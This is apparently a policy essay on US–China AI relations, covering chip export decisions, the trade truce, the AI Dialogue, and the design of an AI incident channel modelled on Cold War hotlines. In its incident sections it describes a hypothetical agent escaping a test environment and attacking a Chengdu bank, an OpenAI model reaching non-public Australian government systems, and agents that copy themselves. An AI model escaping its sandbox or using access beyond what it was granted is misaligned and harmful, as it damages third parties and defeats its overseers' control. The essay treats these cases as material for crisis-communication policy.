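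The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong are the most revealing because US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China. Under those rules the chips have already arrived, and only Beijing is keeping them out of the mainland. They can't all be part of the $2.4 billion, because that would put the price at only $4,000 each. Nvidia may have sold some of them in another quarter, or it may not have been paid yet.

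On 17 November, Colette Kress, who was running Nvidia after Huang's resignation, told investors that the company had stopped shipping these products to China. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) also reports that Nvidia left them out of its forecast for the next quarter. Kress did not explain why shipments had stopped or say whether the halt was permanent. Beijing's import limits may have left Nvidia without buyers, or the company may have become cautious while Congress was investigating it.

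Beijing has mostly rationed the H200 rather than refused it. Allowing the big internet companies about 10,000 chips each can relieve their worst shortages without letting Nvidia take the market that Huawei is supposed to grow into. Rhodium Group also noted that the sliding scale rewards this behaviour. If Washington allows better American chips whenever Chinese ones improve, Beijing can get better offers by backing Huawei.

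This means the US is unlikely to win much from China by offering the H200, whether on soybeans or AI safety. It doesn't show what Beijing would concede for a Blackwell chip, which Trump has not offered.

### Chips at the 2026 summits

If Trump were making concessions on chips to get AI talks, those concessions should appear around the meetings where the two governments arranged the talks. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said chip export controls did not come up in Beijing in May, although Trump recalled some talk of the H200.

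In September Greer said the New York talks excluded controls on both AI chips and chipmaking equipment, which Stanciuc describes as the subject Beijing had most consistently wanted to reopen. Five days later the leaders announced the AI Dialogue and the incident channel, with no public change to any chip control.

Beijing had accepted few H200 chips by the time it agreed to the dialogue, which weakens the case a critic could make that the US offered the chips in advance to secure it.

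### The November data-centre rule

The next change tightened the controls. A Chinese company that could not import Blackwell chips could still rent them abroad, for example in Malaysia, and use them over the internet. On 19 November 2026, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, a rule took effect that requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre in the world that supplies "significant" computing power to companies based in China. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) sets out the terms.

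The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or roughly 15,800 units, so the limit is equivalent to about 760 H200s. Several Chinese internet companies each recently obtained more than ten times as many directly. An operator can't avoid the limit by spreading chips over several sites, because linked data centres that share work count as one.

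The rule also requires licences for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

One part of the rule loosens restrictions by repealing most of a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration issued in January 2025, including its controls on AI model weights. But Trump officials had announced in May 2025 that they would not enforce the scheme, so the repeal changed little in practice and can hardly count as a concession to China.

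The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A Council on Foreign Relations fellow had never seen the bureau issue a rule it did not write, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Earlier reports had described differences between Bessent and Lutnick over chip exports, as China Money Network's *China Chip Controls Put Nvidia Leadership and U.S. Policy Under Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) notes. Bessent's Treasury also leads the American side of the AI Dialogue, so the department with the most to lose from upsetting Beijing helped write the tighter controls.

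The timing suggests a domestic cause. Huang had resigned on 12 November after a scandal over his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. US intelligence agencies suspect that a woman linked to him may be a Chinese spy, although much about the case remains unclear. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. A week later, Washington barred Megaspeed and six other companies from buying advanced chips without a licence.

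Beijing did not end the truce in response to either step. On 24 November, the day after the Megaspeed decision, it extended the suspension of some of its controls on dual-use exports to the United States until 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). This counts against the fear that China's control of rare earths has stopped the United States from changing its chip policy, but it is only early evidence because Beijing could still respond when the suspensions expire in January.

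### What Congress may take off the table

Congress is also trying to limit what Trump can offer. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add three chip curbs to the annual defence bill, and Beijing called them a threat to global supply chains (Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill (Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

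Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that his approval was the last the measures needed to join the defense bill and that lawmakers could release the text within days.

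| Measure | Main terms | Effect on a deal with Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | No sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; Congress gets 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips; limits on remote access | Trump could not offer the best chips, and Congress could stop an H200 deal |
| Chip Security Act | The Commerce Department must require location tracking or inventory checks for exported AI chips | Smuggling gets harder, so licensed chips become more valuable |
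| MATCH Act | Limits on sales and servicing of foreign chipmaking tools; allies get 150 days to align their own rules | Relief on tools would need Congress as well as the president |

Negotiators have already softened the third measure. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, would need American permission to service restricted tools in China but would not face an outright ban.

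None of this is law yet. Last year Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to remove a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the defence bill. The company is now in a weaker position. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang said he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. Scott opened the hearing by saying "our national security was jeopardized" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

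Trump still supports Huang and phoned him twice during that absence (Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*). Trump may object to the measures again, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, and vetoing one over chips would be awkward during a smuggling scandal.

If the bill becomes law this month, the ban on Blackwell sales will last until at least mid-2028. Mallaby's exchange of chips for safety would then have to use the H200, which Beijing has been rationing, or wait until the last months of Trump's term.

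### Sorting the decisions

| Decision | Kind | What China gave |
|---|---|---|
| H20 restricted, April 2025 | Tightened | Nothing |
| H20 sales allowed, July–August 2025 | Partly traded for commerce, partly changed for commercial reasons at home | Possibly magnet licences |
| Affiliates rule suspended, November 2025 | Traded for commerce | Suspension of its October rare-earth controls |
| H200 sales allowed, December 2025–January 2026 | Changed for domestic or commercial reasons | Nothing announced |
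| Affiliates suspension extended, November 2026 | Traded for commerce | Two-month extensions of its own suspensions |
| Data-centre rule, November 2026 | Tightened | Nothing |
| Megaspeed and six others barred, November 2026 | Tightened | Nothing |

None of the decisions traded chip controls for safety. The record therefore fits the prediction that controls would be traded for trade concessions better than the hope that they would be traded for safety, though the critics expected worse than what happened. Most of the controls that Washington traded were only weeks or months old, and in return it got Chinese export licences more than soybean purchases. Washington also dropped its short-lived 2025 restriction on chip-design software during the same trade fight. It has not visibly loosened the older controls on chipmaking tools.

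The H200 is the exception, and it should worry the critics most. Trump loosened a long-standing control on this powerful chip without any known Chinese concession in return. The 30-day review in the AI Overwatch Act might have prevented that.

Supporters of narrow talks can point to September 2026, when the two governments agreed on a dialogue and a channel with chips officially off the agenda. The tightening of chip controls in November also resembles what McGuire recommended, but a scandal at Nvidia seems to have caused it, so it may not last.

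Some of these classifications could change with better evidence. Nobody has published a record of what Trump and Xi said about chips at Busan, or shown whether Xi asked for the H200. If Beijing privately promised something in return for the H200, such as faster magnet licences, the H200 decision would move to "traded for commerce". An explanation from Nvidia for the November halt would show whether Washington, Beijing or the company now controls the flow of licensed chips.

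The data-centre rule is also hard to classify definitively. The Commerce Department is taking comments on it until 19 January, so it will still be open to revision when the truce expires on 10 January. Trump officials said in 2025 that they had always meant the H20 ban as a bargaining chip, and they could say the same about this rule. If Washington softens it this winter while Beijing extends its suspension of rare-earth controls, the rule will look like another new control made to be traded.

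## Whether agreements between two leaders last

The trade truce, which now expires on 10 January, and the AI Dialogue both depend heavily on Trump and Xi wanting to keep them. Bessent said in his November speech that the two presidents' relationship now defines relations between their countries, Newsroom America reported. In Shenzhen, Trump assured Xi that there would be no trouble "as long as you and I are in charge", according to Ng. AI will presumably still be dangerous after Trump's term ends in January 2029, so an AI risk deal would have to work with other people in charge.

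### The "G2"

Trump called the Busan meeting the "G2" beforehand and again afterwards, when he posted that "my G2 meeting" would lead to "everlasting peace and success". His defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, soon used the term too.

The American economist Fred Bergsten argued in 2005 that the two big economies had to keep talking to find a way of living together, as McDonald (2025) recounts in *And then there were two*. Some readers took this as a call for joint rule of the world. The Australian strategist Hugh White told McDonald that Americans who liked Bergsten's idea in the 2010s still expected China to be the second power rather than an equal, which never appealed to Beijing.

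Trump's version of the "G2" is more attractive to Beijing because it seems to accept China as an equal. Jianlu Bi, a political analyst in Beijing, read it that way in MercoPress' *Trump calls meeting with Xi a "G2" summit* (2025), but added that China wants the whole international community to manage world affairs. The Chinese Foreign Ministry likewise spoke of a "multipolar world". A nationalist Chinese blog, however, wrote that Europe no longer mattered, "let alone Japan or India".

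America's allies and partners fear much the same thing. Mira Rapp-Hooper, who advised Biden on Asia, said that people in Japan, Australia and India hear the United States deferring to China at their expense. Kurt Campbell, who designed Barack Obama's "pivot" to Asia, said China had used the idea to make its neighbours feel insecure. Both worked for Democratic presidents and are not neutral about Trump, but they know these governments well.

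Washington has worked with other countries on AI rather than acting as if it and China formed a G2. Around the G7 meeting in June 2026, American officials and AI executives discussed a US-led effort to coordinate global standards, according to Curi and Caputo. In November, the United States signed an AI declaration with nine other countries. For US allies, the more realistic worry than a G2 is that Trump and Xi will settle something that affects them without consulting them.

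### What two governments can settle alone

The US and Chinese governments don't need anyone else's permission to compare safety tests, warn each other of incidents or keep officers in charge of their own weapons. Nearly all frontier developers are American or Chinese, so the two governments could also agree on rules for releasing the most capable models.

Agreements between the two leaders need the cooperation of other governments if they include hardware. The Dutch and Japanese governments license exports of their own companies' chipmaking machines. Even if Trump dropped every American rule on these machines, he could not promise Xi one from ASML. In a small example of other governments' influence, Beijing agreed at Busan to release materials that foreign factories need for older kinds of chip. Kari Heerman, in a collection of commentaries that Brookings published after the meeting, attributes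 that step to Dutch government action rather than American pressure.

An agreement between two governments is a reasonable place to start on incidents, but it would leave out many of the victims, because incidents can also involve third countries. In June 2026, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for health insurance statistics, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. In a similar incident, the planned US–China channel could carry a warning to Beijing, but the September texts would not require anyone to warn Canberra.

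### What summits make possible

The best argument for leader diplomacy on AI is that talks between officials had stalled, with no second round after Geneva. AI Safety China's *China-US launch AI dialogue* described Trump and Xi's May 2026 decision as a promise to end a two-year freeze in official contact on AI safety. Their officials met four months later.

Officials on both sides needed that instruction. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both systems, in which the people who know how to test frontier models lack political authority and the people with authority don't know how to test them. An official who proposed talks would have had to get past several agencies that claim responsibility for the subject, whereas a president can choose someone for the job.

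Leaders also speed up agreements. The United States proposed the incident channel, and within a week it was in both governments' published texts. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons took far longer. But the negotiators saved much of that time by not defining what counts as an incident, which is the hardest part.

George Chen, a partner at the consultancy The Asia Group, told Ng that farm trade is easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that early results there could help the United States and China trust each other. This is plausible, but by late 2026 the two countries had been agreeing on soybeans for a year, and that had led to only a little progress on AI.

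### Agreeing first and negotiating later

Jonathan Czin, writing in the Brookings collection, expected serious negotiation to come after the Busan deal rather than before it, and thought this would suit Beijing. He wrote that the deal was ambiguous enough for both sides to claim victory and "make mischief later". His colleague Ryan Hass pointed out that the two governments published different versions of the deal. Three earlier truces in 2025, negotiated in Geneva, London and Madrid, had similar problems and did not last.

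The September texts on AI avoid one of these faults because the two versions match, but that is partly because they contain so little. Officials still have to write the definitions. Suppose American experts want developers to report every escape from a test environment, while Chinese experts want them to report only escapes that damage another country's network. The two teams could argue for months, and if neither gives way, only the leaders can settle it.

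The leaders may not have time to discuss AI in detail. Their Shenzhen meeting lasted about an hour, and Trump brought up the Strait of Hormuz, Iran's nuclear ambitions, the trade balance and farm sales in his opening remarks alone. If interpretation took a third of the hour and the leaders split the rest equally among AI and those four subjects, AI got about eight minutes.

The 2026 timetable was also unusual. Bessent called the four meetings "historic in their frequency", but two came about because China happened to host APEC in the same year that the United States hosted the G20. In 2027 Vietnam will host APEC and Britain the G20. Trump and Xi can still meet at those summits or visit each other, but officials will have fewer automatic deadlines.

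A personal relationship can also sour quickly. Wang Xiangwei, a former editor of the South China Morning Post, warned after Busan that Trump, who had praised a G2 on social media, could use the same feed to "excoriate China tomorrow". He has not done so so far, even after the new American chip rule in November.

### How China kept the Phase One deal

The Phase One agreement of January 2020 is the best-measured bargain between Trump and Xi. China promised to buy $200 billion more American goods and services over 2020 and 2021 than it would have at its 2017 rate. In 2022, Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute for International Economics found from trade statistics that China had bought about $289 billion of the promised total of $502 billion, or 57%.

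The 57% figure makes the result look better than it was, because most of the target was trade that already existed. Two years of purchases at the 2017 level would have come to about $302 billion. China bought less than that, so it bought none of the extra $200 billion. Purchases of farm goods came closest to their target, at 83%, while energy purchases reached only 37%.

China had some excuse for missing the targets. The pandemic began as the two sides signed, and it stopped most tourism and student travel, which counted as purchases of American services. Boeing was also struggling to deliver aircraft because of its own problems. But the targets would have been very ambitious even without a pandemic.

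China missed its targets under the Phase One trade deal even though negotiators had written a long, detailed agreement before the signing, with numbers for each category and each year. Vague summit texts therefore don't fully explain broken promises. The detail did let an economist in Washington calculate exactly how far short China fell, which would have been impossible with a promise to "cooperate on agriculture".

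### Busan's promises a year later

China seems to have done better on the soybeans it promised in Busan. In September 2026 Bessent said Beijing was meeting its commitment to buy 25 million tonnes but falling short on a separate pledge to buy other farm products, according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). Bessent negotiated these deals, so he has a reason to call them a success, but his admission of a shortfall makes the rest of his account more believable.

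The soybean target was also much easier than the Phase One targets China missed, which required it to buy far more than usual. Rapp-Hooper wrote after Busan that the promised soybean purchases roughly equalled what China had bought in past years, and China kept to them. An AI promise could easily be kept for the same reason. If both governments pledged to test models in ways they already do, they would keep the pledge and could claim perfect compliance.

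Nobody can calculate a similar score for rare earths, because the two governments never agreed on what China had promised. The White House said China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed export controls. China described a much narrower commitment and kept the licences it had introduced in April 2025. China has been breaking the agreement for a year by the American account, but not by its own. ChinaTechNews' *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026) reports that Washington was still pressing Beijing over supplies of rare-earth magnets and other critical minerals in September 2026.

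The truce has held. Bessent announced on 23 September that the two sides would move its expiry from 10 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. China formalized its part on 9 November, suspending an additional 24% tariff on American goods until the new date while keeping a 10% one, according to Yicai Global's *China Extends Trade Truce With US by Two Months* (2026). Bessent had wanted to see whether "a bigger deal" was possible instead of a series of small ones. CNA's *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026) reports that Beijing described the two months as time to evaluate how both sides had carried out their promises.

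The Brookings scholars were too pessimistic about how long the truce would last. Czin thought it might break down and need another rescue before the end of 2025, and Rapp-Hooper expected a "fleeting" détente. The truce is now 13 months old. Rapp-Hooper did say that the visits planned for 2026 would probably sustain it for some months, which looks right. The extension covers the Shenzhen and Miami meetings and expires a few weeks after the second. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) named the new chip curbs, the unfinished tariff deal and politics in Washington as the next tests.

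Mutual threats probably help to explain why this truce outlived the others. Either side can retaliate if the other breaks it, Trump by raising tariffs and China by no longer issuing rare-earth licences. In 2020 Beijing did not yet have a rare-earth licensing system to use as a threat.

An AI agreement would lack a threat of this kind. If China hid a serious incident, Washington could hide its own in response, but that would leave Americans no safer. It could also impose a tariff, but that would make the AI talks part of the trade dispute.

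### Who runs the AI talks

Bessent leads the US side, with Trade Representative Jamieson Greer beside him in New York. A senior official told Curi and Caputo that the two were chosen because they were already "the point guys on China". Trump seems to have picked the Treasury for Bessent's standing with Beijing rather than for the department's knowledge of AI.

The Treasury has some relevant experience. It has worked with American banks on the software flaws that AI models find, and Bessent helped calm a dispute between Anthropic and the administration. People familiar with the matter told Curi and Caputo that AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure trust Bessent.

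But most of the government's technical expertise is elsewhere. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models, is part of the Commerce Department. The National Security Agency has expertise in hacking, and the Energy Department has expertise in nuclear weapons. Asia Society lists at least nine American bodies that could contribute and finds that none is clearly responsible for evaluating models, deciding on their release or talking to rivals about AI risk. It isn't clear how many AI specialists support Bessent on the dialogue. He could borrow some from Commerce, but they answer to Howard Lutnick, who has reportedly disagreed with him over chip exports. Lutnick also led the AI discussions at a G20 meeting in North Carolina in September.

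Bessent's other duties conflict with his role in the AI risk talks. Less than two weeks before he discussed shared risks with the Chinese, he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Most American officials would probably say something similar, but a negotiator who believes it will find it hard to accept any limit that slows American companies.

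Vice Premier He Lifeng, who led the Chinese team in New York, once ran the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, so he has more experience with industrial policy than a typical trade negotiator. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported in July that China wanted technical rather than political talks on AI and would spend about a month deciding which ministries should attend.

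In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Sheehan recommends talking to the science ministry about where the technology is heading, the industry ministry about applications and standards, and the Foreign Ministry about international rules. He expected either the planning agency or the Foreign Ministry's arms control department to lead a Chinese delegation. China's top trade negotiator led the delegation instead, and the Commerce Ministry said that follow-up would continue under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times.

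This arrangement protects the AI talks while trade relations are good, because He and Bessent will keep meeting about trade and can add AI to the agenda. If the truce collapses in January, it endangers the AI talks, because the same people would be fighting over tariffs. It also doesn't guarantee that they will discuss AI. ChinaTechNews reported that in September Bessent and the Chinese side discussed holding the next AI meeting in Shenzhen during the APEC summit. The summit took place, but neither government has confirmed an AI session there.

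### A new Congress and a new president

The AI Dialogue has no basis in treaty or law. The next American president could end it by not scheduling a meeting, which is roughly how the Geneva channel ended in 2025. Xi has no term limit and may well stay in office longer than Trump, so Beijing has reason to discount any American promise that runs past January 2029.

Congress will change much sooner. Democrats won control of it in the November elections, and the new members take their seats on 3 January, a week before the truce expires. Brian Mast, who called America "the superhero" and China the "supervillain" of the AI race (*US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest*, 2026), will lose his committee chair. That is unlikely to make Congress much friendlier to a bargain over chips, because nearly all the Democrats on his committee voted for his chip bill.

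Democrats may be more open to the talks themselves. Senator Andy Kim of New Jersey, a former diplomat, told Semafor in May that he was open to dialogue but needed to see the details. Semafor found that opinion on the talks did not divide neatly by party.

Congress can't easily stop a treasury secretary from meeting a Chinese vice premier, but it can stop the technical work that should follow. Since 2011, a clause in NASA's budget has barred the agency from working directly with China without special clearance. A similar clause for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would leave Treasury Secretary Bessent free to talk but keep the center's technical experts out of the talks. Congress could instead fund a permanent staff, which would give the dialogue a better chance of surviving a change of president.

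### What soybeans can and cannot teach

Some lessons from the purchase deals apply directly to AI. Promises need numbers and dates, and the two governments should publish the same text. Someone outside government should be able to check the result, as Bown did with trade statistics. Washington and Beijing could do this with little effort by announcing when each AI meeting took place, which agencies attended and how many test methods they exchanged.

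Other features of a purchase deal have no equivalent in AI.

| | Buying soybeans | Warning of an AI incident | Keeping a dangerous model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| How outsiders can check | Trade statistics | Only if the incident comes to light some other way | Open releases are public, but secret transfers are not |
| Value of keeping 80% of the promise | About 80% | Depends on which incidents went unreported | Possibly nothing |
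| Making up for a failure | Buy more next year | A late warning may be useless | Nobody can recall a published model |
| Who has to act | Importers, many of them state-owned | A developer, then its government | Private developers |

The second row is the most important. If China buys 20 million tonnes of soybeans instead of 25 million, American farmers still sell most of what they expected. But if ten Chinese models could help someone make a pathogen and Beijing keeps eight of them closed, a terrorist can download one of the other two. China met 83% of its commitment on farm goods in Phase One, which would be a respectable result for a trade deal, but the same rate of compliance would be dangerous in a deal on open-weight models.

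Purchase deals also put most of the burden on China, which has to buy, while the United States mainly has to sell. An AI risk deal would require American developers to change what they do too, and Beijing would want to verify the changes. Phase One gives no evidence about whether Washington would keep that kind of promise.

Short renewals may suit some AI commitments. A two-month extension gives each government a reason to comply until the next one, as delivering chips in stages would. This works for a promise to hold back, such as not releasing a model, although the damage from breaking it lasts much longer than two months. It works badly for anything the two sides have to build together. A laboratory will not assign its best people to a joint testing programme, and a ministry will not train staff to answer night-time calls about a runaway model, if the arrangement may lapse in January.

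## Whether the incident channel and the military pledge can work

An incident channel needs people at both ends who are trained to act on a warning. Washington and Beijing have published very little about who those people would be or what they would do. The channel would fail if warnings came too late or nobody believed them. The military pledge that Bessent reported from Shenzhen is even vaguer, because only one government has described it. If either military ignored the pledge, outsiders might never find out.

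### What the channel has to specify

When Bessent described the American proposal on 20 September, he did not explain how the system would work (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Eight weeks later, EconoTimes found that public statements still left out who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident and what either side should do after an alert.

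The most detailed public design for an incident channel comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Elmgren and Koh set out provisional recommendations in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. They want a voluntary channel for sharing technical facts, with accusations and intelligence handled through other channels.

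| Question | What the governments have made public | What Elmgren and Koh propose |
|---|---|---|
| Which events should a government report? | "Serious" incidents involving its own models, according to Bessent, with no definition | Sudden events that endanger life or property and need an urgent, large-scale response |
| Who decides that an event qualifies? | Nothing | Each government, since reporting is voluntary |
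| How fast? | Quickly, according to Bessent, with no deadline | Faster than existing hotlines allow |
| Through whom? | A direct line between the governments, with no named office | Possibly the State Department and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with China's Foreign Ministry and internet regulator |
| What does the sender disclose? | Nothing | Technical facts about the incident |
| What does the receiver do? | Nothing | Get the message to technical experts quickly, with no enforceable duty |

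Elmgren and Koh set a high threshold for reporting an incident over the channel. The July incidents at Anthropic probably would not have met it, because none called for a large-scale emergency response. The threshold spares officials a stream of minor reports but could leave the channel unused for years, so Elmgren and Koh propose that the two sides exchange routine information over it between emergencies.

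They would also put the channel in civilian agencies, because military contacts are especially likely to stop when relations sour. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University instead wants a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents (Baptista and Chen, 2026, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*). The choice depends on what the AI has damaged. A banking regulator can handle an incident at a bank, but an AI agent inside a missile command network requires officers who can order their own forces to hold fire. The two governments may need both channels and a rule for when to use each.

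China already has some of the domestic arrangements that an incident channel would need. Elmgren and Koh point out that its 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. But two Chinese ministries have since proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, partly to stop AI from escaping control, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). If those controls covered technical details of a model, a Chinese laboratory might need a licence before it could explain an accident to Americans. An exemption for emergencies would solve this if it were in place before an accident.

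### An invented accident

Suppose an American laboratory is testing an agent that looks for flaws in payment software. The engineers built a copy of a bank's network for it to attack but misconfigured a server, so the agent gets out onto the internet. It finds a real bank in Chengdu that uses the same software and continues its attack there.

| Hours after the escape | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 | The agent has corrupted account records, and the bank stops all payments |
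| 6 | Chinese investigators trace the attack to servers in the United States |
| 10 | An engineer at the laboratory notices strange traffic in the logs |
| 14 | The company's lawyers agree to tell the US government |
| 18 | American officials decide that the incident is serious and warn Beijing |

Beijing knows about the damage for 16 hours before it gets an explanation, and for 12 of those hours it knows that the attack came from America. A faster line would hardly help, since a message takes seconds to send and people cause the rest of the delay. But an unsuitable line could make the delay much longer. Elmgren and Koh note that the Defense Telephone Link, the existing line between the two defence ministries, requires 48 hours' notice for a call. If the Americans had to rely on it, Beijing would hear from them 66 hours after the escape.

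The warning might also never come. The engineer could miss the traffic, as Anthropic missed incidents until it reviewed old test runs, or the company could notice but keep quiet for fear of lawsuits. Lim and Kok call private-sector involvement a missing element of the plan, and in this case it matters more than anything the diplomats do. A domestic rule requiring laboratories to report a suspected escape within an hour would save three hours here, and the US could adopt it without China's agreement.

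Hours 6 to 18 are the most dangerous. Chinese officials see an attack on a bank coming from American servers, perhaps during a dispute over Taiwan, and have to decide whether to respond, though software may respond before they decide. Jiang warns that one country's defensive AI could react automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other country could mistake this reaction for an attack and retaliate. If a Chinese system disables the server the agent is using, and that server also hosts an Ohio hospital's records, the hospital loses access to them and Washington may not yet know why.

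A short early message could prevent some of this. In Jiang's proposal, a government could say that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The last option is the most useful because officials can send it before they understand what has happened. Beijing could also ask at hour 6 whether the agent was American. A reply that Washington did not yet know but was investigating would be unsatisfying, but better than no reply.

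Beijing would still have to believe the message, since a government that had attacked the bank on purpose might also call it an accident. American officials could make their account more credible by including facts that Chinese engineers can test, such as the addresses the agent was using and a way to stop it. If the engineers block those addresses and the attack ends, they have some reason to trust the rest. But those details might also reveal the flaw in the payment software, which American banks use too, so the officials would have to choose between convincing Beijing quickly and waiting for a patch.

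If a Chinese agent damaged an American bank, the delay would probably come later in the chain. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, whose work Baptista and Chen cite, writes that nobody in the Chinese system wants to contact the United States until the top leaders have settled on a response, which can take days. Washington might also not believe the message. Lim and Kok report that on 8 September, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. If the agent belonged to one of those companies, few American officials would readily believe that it had escaped by accident.

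### What Washington and Moscow wrote down

Christopher LaRoche made a similar argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, according to EconoTimes. He cites the Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow as an example of crisis communication. But he thinks that for an AI channel to work, the United States and China would need shared criteria for when an incident warrants a warning and a common understanding of how to respond to one, and they have neither. Without these, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

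The Cold War precedents support LaRoche, although Washington and Moscow didn't settle everything at once. During the Cuban missile crisis, the White House needed about 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963, the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link. Their memorandum specified the cable route and the equipment but did not list any events that either side had to report.

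The hotline proved useful in the Six-Day War of 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, President Lyndon Johnson sent aircraft towards it and told Moscow over the hotline that they were only going to investigate. An AI channel would have a similar purpose, to explain an alarming event before the other side draws its own conclusion.

Washington and Moscow added the missing rules in September 1971, in an agreement on reducing the risk of accidental nuclear war. Each had to notify the other immediately if an accidental or unauthorised incident might set off a nuclear weapon, or if its missile warning systems detected unidentified objects or showed signs of interference. Both duties applied only if the event could create a risk of war. The two governments also promised advance notice of missile launches that would leave their own territory in the other's direction.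 A government whose weapon was involved in an accident had to make every effort to disable or destroy it.

Most of this would carry over to AI. A government could report an escaped agent, ask about suspicious activity it could not identify, and give notice before a large cyber exercise that might look like an attack. The duty to disable the weapon would become a duty to shut down the agent. If the September texts had included even these four points, the Americans in the Chengdu case would have had much less to decide at hour 14.

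The comparison with nuclear weapons also has limits. Governments owned the weapons and knew where they were, while private companies run most frontier models and may not notice when one escapes their control. An agent can copy itself to other machines, so shutting down the laboratory's copy may not end the incident.

Three weeks after the Geneva talks, Ruhl (2024) looked to the past for a model in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*. But *Call Me Maybe*, a report for philanthropists on hotlines, found little empirical evidence that they work. Such evidence is hard to get because nobody can observe a war that a phone call prevented. The 1963 Washington–Moscow link is encouraging mainly because both governments used it and kept it in working order, with operators exchanging test messages every hour.

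### The calls that Beijing did not answer

The US–China record is worse, and some cases closely resemble the invented one. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The US government said it had used an outdated map, but many people in China thought the attack was deliberate, and Chinese officials did not answer when US officials called. As in the invented case, an American system had done serious damage to Chinese property, and the US explanation sounded convenient.

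In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew landed on the island, where China held them for 11 days. Elmgren and Koh report that China again did not answer American calls on the hotline between the two capitals.

In February 2023, a Chinese balloon entered American airspace. Beijing said publicly that it was a civilian airship blown off course, but Washington called it a spy balloon and shot it down. Beijing then refused a call from the American defence secretary, although the line worked and Chinese officials knew who was calling. Its Defence Ministry later said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a call.

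A new line would not remove that choice. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University is more hopeful. He told Lim and Kok that a channel requires the two sides only to recognise shared vulnerabilities, not to trust each other. He thinks designated contacts and agreed classes of incident would help officials establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. These measures would probably help most by reducing delay, since a Chinese duty officer following an agreed procedure needs less guidance from above, but they would help less if China's leaders wanted to show anger by staying silent.

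One remedy is for the two governments to authorise duty officers to confirm receipt and pass technical details to an engineer without discussing blame. A Chinese official could then receive the runaway agent's addresses while the leadership decided how to respond. The Tsinghua scholar quoted in *China US launch AI dialogue* also proposed joint or parallel exercises. Rehearsing the Chengdu case would quickly show both sides where their own procedures stall.

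In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose placing the channel inside a standing forum where the two countries would agree on definitions, share information routinely, set up notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. The reviews would be valuable because the two sides would use each accident to improve the rules for the next. Godek and Elmgren model the forum on the regular talks on military safety at sea that the two countries began in 1998. Those talks have lasted, but they did not prevent the 2001 collision, and China cancelled a round after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022.

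### The nuclear statement of 2024

The military pledge also has a precedent from November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments made this affirmation public. It covers one decision that very few people can make, so it is fairly clear what would break it.

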